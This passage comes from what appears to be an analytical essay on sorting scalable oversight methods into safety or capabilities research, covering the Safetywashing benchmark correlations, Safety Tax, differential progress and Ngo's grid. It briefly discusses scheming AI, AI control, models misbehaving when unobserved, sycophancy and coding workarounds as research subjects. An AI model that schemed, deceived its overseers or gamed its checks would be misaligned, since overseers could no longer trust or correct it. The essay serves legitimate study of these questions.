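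Another researcher shared his doubts about amplification but thought that methods for drawing out what a strong model already knows might achieve much more. OpenAI's alignment lead at the time also expected oversight to provide very precise training signals, and so much, though not all, of what is needed to align AI systems that do research at roughly human level.

If Greenblatt is right about the limit, the value of oversight for safety depends on what people do when they reach it. They could use well-supervised systems to find better methods for supervising later ones, or they could go on to build more powerful systems that the old methods can't supervise. In the second case, they would have reached that point sooner because the old methods worked well. If a method kept working in tests against deceptive models as the gap in ability grew, that would be evidence against the limit.

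Greenblatt also disagreed with an AI laboratory employee who argued, in response to his April post, that the safety community invests too much in research on scheming relative to scalable oversight. He agreed that researchers had done too little to make AI better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. But he thought they had also done too little research on *AI control*, which tries to keep AI from causing harm even if it is scheming, and too few experiments on deliberately misaligned models.

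He guessed that about a third of the risk comes from AI that schemes before it has made human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later on. He would still put about 1.5 times as much effort into the early schemers as into making a handover go well, because useful work on the handover is harder to find. If effort should be proportional to the size of a risk times the value of a unit of work on it, these figures imply that he considers a unit of work on early scheming about three times as valuable:

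$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\,x}{\tfrac{2}{3}\,y} = 1.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x}{y} = 3.$$

The employee replied that there was plenty to try in work on the handover, such as building environments where AI could practice alignment research. Greenblatt didn't think environments like those in Anthropic's April 2026 study would help directly. The employee conceded that work on the handover blends into ordinary capabilities research, which makes it "more socially awkward to do as a safety researcher".

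## Tests for sorting research into safety and capabilities

Opinions about the label would matter less if researchers could measure whether a project makes AI safer or only more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), many of whom work at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to do this in *Safetywashing* for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. A company could do this without lying if its new model scored higher on a "safety" benchmark merely because it was larger.

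### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

Models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. Ren and colleagues used this to give each model a single capability score:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test so that the models averaged 0 with a variance of 1.
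3. They looked for the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. They added up each model's rescaled results using those weights.

In symbols, if *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, then

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}.$$

A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

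The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. (This form assumes no ties.) Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings −100%. If five models came in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third changed places, the correlation would be 90%.

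For comparison, American students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark.

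| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
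| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Replacing the capability score with the amount of computation used in training gave similar results.

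Ren and colleagues think nobody could have predicted this list by argument. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but only ETHICS scores rose with capability, perhaps because ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of ethics rather than its behavior. They therefore want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability, and want researchers to concentrate on problems that aren't solved just by making models larger.

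The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues conclude from the two benchmarks' high correlations that many oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". They also list the familiar arguments on each side, that nobody can supervise superhuman AI without scalable oversight and that scalable oversight merely removes a bottleneck late in the development of capabilities. They call such arguments dubious and rely on the correlations instead.

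### Correlation and cause

A correlation across models can't show how a method changes any one model. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on both an ability test and an honesty test. A new method then raises each honesty score by 10 points and leaves ability unchanged. The correlation is 100% before and after, even though the method improved only honesty.

The conclusion about oversight methods has this weakness. Experimenters use QuALITY to check a judge's verdicts. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI assistant scored well above both people alone and the assistant alone. The assistant was the same model throughout, so a larger model can't explain the gain. A narrower complaint in *Safetywashing* still holds. These experiments measure accuracy, and an accurate verdict on a reading question is weak evidence that the judge would catch a model trying to deceive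 her.

Researchers could agree to hold the model fixed whenever they test a safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early research on how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for general ability, and later work drifted away from them. They would rather build the control into the benchmark, and their example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, mixes calibration with ability:

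$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{calibration error})^2 + \text{refinement}.$$

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but refinement is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Elasky and colleagues made a similar correction by giving equal weight to a judge's verdicts on right and wrong solutions.

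*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper, concludes that safety problems which shrink as models improve can be left to capability researchers. A commenter, shash42, answered that the correlations describe how AI happened to develop. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. Someone could also choose which models to include to get a convenient result. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not hold for stronger models, but defended them as a practical first step in finding the safety problems that will persist. According to the post, the correlation for TruthfulQA already seemed lower among weaker models. All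 the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

The sample of 26 models is also small. Chatbot Arena ratings had a 62.1% correlation with capability, but by the usual approximation, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Many of the models belong to the same families, which makes the estimate even less certain. Correlations near 90%, positive or negative, are much more certain than those in the middle.

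Following instructions can remain a safety problem even if larger models do it more reliably. Suppose a new model ignores its instructions in 0.1% of its actions, compared with 1% for the old one, but companies trust it with a hundred times as many actions. It then ignores its instructions ten times as often in total. Leaving the problem to capability researchers is reasonable only if the improvement arrives early enough and is large enough for the work people give the model.

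### One model before and after safety training

More recent studies do hold the model fixed. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took models that had already learned to reason at length and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, whereas SafeChain has long reasoning before the answer. The team measured reasoning on three tests of mathematics and science, and had another model judge the answers to 1,000 new harmful questions. The results for their main model, s1.1-32B, were as follows:

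| Stage | Average on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable but much less safe. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training.

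Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results leave this uncertain. A model trained on 1,000 examples of brief, identical reasoning may learn to reason less, which is a fault of the examples. After training on SafeChain, a second model lost only 1 point on the science test, though its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. That model came from the same family as the one that wrote SafeChain's reasoning. A third model lost 8 points on the same test and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples reduce capability less when they resemble the model's own reasoning.

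Later work has built on that idea. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model toward refusing, lets it write its own safety examples and trains it on them. On a very small Qwen model, this produced better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method and comparable reasoning. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, according to a review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to preserve general ability with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore seems too strong in claiming that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" reduce general performance.

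These studies measure safety mostly by whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the requests that Huang and colleagues counted as harmful include one for a Spanish swear word. None of the studies tested amplification, debate or the other oversight methods. But they show that researchers can measure both sides of the trade-off on a single model.

### Safety gain against capability gain

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had proposed a rule based on such measurements two years earlier, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They say that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability, and they call any increase in general capability from a safety method a *capabilities externality*. Under their rule, researchers should first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, then its effect on tests that track general ability.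 A stricter version, for more cautious researchers, allows almost no externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which warns an operator when a system meets something unfamiliar. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier more accurate. RLHF is harder to separate from capabilities. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training on their preferences for everyday tasks can amount to making the model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

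We can write the basic rule as a comparison. If *S* is the safety score, *C* the capability score and Δ the change a method causes, the ratio of safety to capability improves when

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} > \frac{\Delta C}{C}.$$

Whether a method passes the test depends on how we measure its gains. Suppose a method raises the share of attacks that a model resists from 90% to 95%, and its score on a programming test from 60% to 66%. Safety has risen by about 6% and capability by 10%, so the method fails. But if we count failures instead, successful attacks have fallen by half and programming failures by only 15%, so it passes. Counting failures seems more sensible for safety, since a single failure can be catastrophic, but researchers haven't agreed on a common unit.

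The strict version also conflicts with what the designers of scalable oversight wanted. They asked for methods that don't reduce capability, and welcomed methods that increase it. Very few methods would satisfy both the designers and the strict version, because capability would have to stay the same. DirectRefusal has no capabilities externality because it made the model less capable, which is also why few companies would use it.

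Hendrycks and Mazeika expect some researchers to object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. They answer that the rest of the field will build those models anyway, and that plenty of neglected safety problems can be worked on now. Their answer is a good reason to choose a different project, but it doesn't help someone who thinks supervising superhuman work is itself the neglected problem.

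### Differential progress and calendar time

The ratio draws on an older idea, differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Applied to research, the rule would be to go ahead with a project if it brings safety forward by more than it brings danger forward.

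Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 60 months, and the research needed to make it adequately safe will take 66. A new oversight method speeds up both, so the capability arrives in 54 months and the safety research finishes in 57. The gap shrinks from six months to three. If developers can agree to wait until the safety research is done, they have to wait only half as long.

But everyone has six months less before the danger arrives, and some work can't go faster. Suppose adequate safety also needs an international inspection agreement, which will take until month *T* whatever researchers do. Safety is then ready only when both parts are, and the gap changes from

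$$\max(66, T) - 60 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \max(57, T) - 54.$$

The method helps only if the agreement is ready before month 60. The gap still falls from six months to three if the agreement is ready by month 57, but it grows to eight if the agreement takes until month 62.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *a note about differential technological development* that he often hears projects defended as good on balance because they advance alignment more than capabilities. He thinks such research usually does more harm than good. In his simplified model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of those, but the other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short for those four pieces, even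 if the project completes all the shareable work.

Soares thinks theoretical work on the nature of minds is especially hard to speed up, while observing how current models behave is easier to divide among researchers. One commenter replied that this matters only if success requires a complete theory. If practical alignment methods are good enough for each generation of AI, and aligned systems can help with the next, the slow theoretical work may not be necessary. Another asked whether building powerful AI also includes work that can't be sped up. If so, a project that speeds up only the capability research that can be divided among researchers might not bring the danger any closer.

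Someone else asked Soares about scalable oversight, noting that it is central to some alignment plans but leaves less time for others. That is a fair description of the problem. Applying his rule would require at least a rough schedule for each plan.

### Counterfactual need

A third rule is to leave out whatever companies will do in time without help. A commenter on David Krueger's forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* applied this rule to scalable oversight. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a problem is more likely to stay neglected if it concerns rare catastrophes, the far future or values that markets ignore, or if it lies outside most researchers' skills.

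Under this rule, the same method can be classified differently at different times. Research on learned graders might have passed in 2018, when few companies wanted them, but it would be much harder to justify in 2026, after DeepSeek and Xiaomi had built their own. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, which is also why the dispute over who would have developed RLHF never ended.

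Ren and colleagues advise working on problems that persist with scale, which is a measurable version of the same rule. They also hope safety researchers will find training techniques that tie safety to capability, so that every later improvement makes models safer too. Such a technique would raise the correlation between safety and capability, and by their advice researchers should then move on to other problems. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a problem never needed safety researchers or that they have already solved it.

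### Failures, methods and intentions

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. Physicists who studied the motion of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on Earth, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing work they will consider useless or harmful. Scalable oversight, one of his examples, can catch misbehavior, but he also expects it to become important for producing good training data once people can no longer label AI outputs correctly by themselves.

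He proposes looking at two features of the research itself:

- **The failures it targets.** Most machine learning research improves average performance. Alignment research should aim at the worst case, including rare misbehavior that a model attempts when it expects nobody to notice.
- **The method it uses.** Research that explains what happens inside a model is better than research that only relates training to behavior, because behavior alone can't reveal a model's motives.

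Ngo puts these features into a grid. Making models larger is in the corner for average-case engineering, which he calls capabilities research. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, is in the opposite corner, which he calls alignment research. Scalable oversight is in the middle square because he treats it as a science of behavior that considers fairly bad cases but not the worst. AI control is next to it on the worst-case side. He says the exact placement is subjective.

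One reader suggested replacing "worst-case" with "robust", meaning that a method has to work when people can't tolerate any failures. A fragile method works only if they can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one. Xiaomi's defenses against cheating were largely fragile in this sense, since the company closed loopholes as it found them. That is acceptable for a coding assistant, but not for a system whose first serious failure may be irreversible.

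Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against asking researchers to name the failure that each project prevents. Accidents in complicated systems usually have many indirect causes, such as time pressure or expensive safety equipment. A method that makes model-written critiques cheaper might not prevent any particular failure but might still lead companies to check more of their software.

The remaining test is what the researchers intend. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to possible projects, defines capabilities work as expanding what AI systems can do and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and faithful to human values. It places scalable oversight, including debate and weak supervision, in the overlap. Ren and colleagues object that the field often calls a paper safety research because of who wrote it, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to prefer that label.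 Intentions also may not separate one method from another. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers wanted better mathematics and Leike and colleagues wanted alignment, but they used very similar training procedures.

### The four methods under each test

The table applies these rules to the four methods. "Safety" or "capability" is the label the rule favors, and "no data" means nobody has made the measurement the rule requires.

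| Test | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain against capability gain | No data | No data | Partial data, leans capability | No data |
| Calendar time lost | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Would developers neglect it? | Unclear | Safety so far | Capability | Unclear |
| Failures targeted in experiments | Capability | Leans safety | Mixed | Capability |
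| Ngo's grid | Middle | Middle | Middle | Not placed |
| Designers' intent | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Do the verdicts conflict? | Yes | Only slightly | Yes | Yes |

The first row is mostly empty because experimenters rarely measured both things. The amplification experiments used toy problems, with a program as the overseer. Most debate studies scored the judge but never trained a model on the verdicts. Weak-to-strong experiments usually counted correct answers, whatever the subject.

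We have partial data on recursive reward modeling if we count similar commercial methods. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models became more capable, and the companies also reported more candid self-assessment and fewer workarounds in code. Those are real improvements in behavior, but the companies measured them only on the work they were training the models to do. Recursive reward modeling also has the sharpest conflict in the table, because its designers wanted safety and developers have since paid for similar methods to improve their products.

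Amplification and weak-to-strong generalization have the opposite problem. Their designers worried about systems that nobody could supervise, but their main experiments measured average accuracy with no one trying to deceive. It is unclear whether either method is neglected. Expert iteration, which is close to amplification, came from research on board games, yet no company is known to use amplification to judge difficult work. Anthropic tried one weak-to-strong method on a commercial model and got no clear gain, so it isn't obvious that companies would hurry to develop the idea. Ngo's grid doesn't mention weak-to-strong generalization, which might belong with scalable oversight, or closer to alignment research in versions that look for signs of truth in the student model's internal activity.

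Debate comes closest to qualifying as safety research. Experimenters have told one side to defend a falsehood and checked whether the judge was fooled, and no commercial system is known to have been trained through debate. Both findings could stop counting in debate's favor, because a company could adopt it next year and lying on instruction is only a stand-in for deliberate deception. To fill debate's empty cell in the first row, researchers could train one copy of a model on a judge's verdicts after debates and another on the same judge's unaided verdicts. They could then compare the two copies on general ability and on how often each deceives a judge when it has something to gain.
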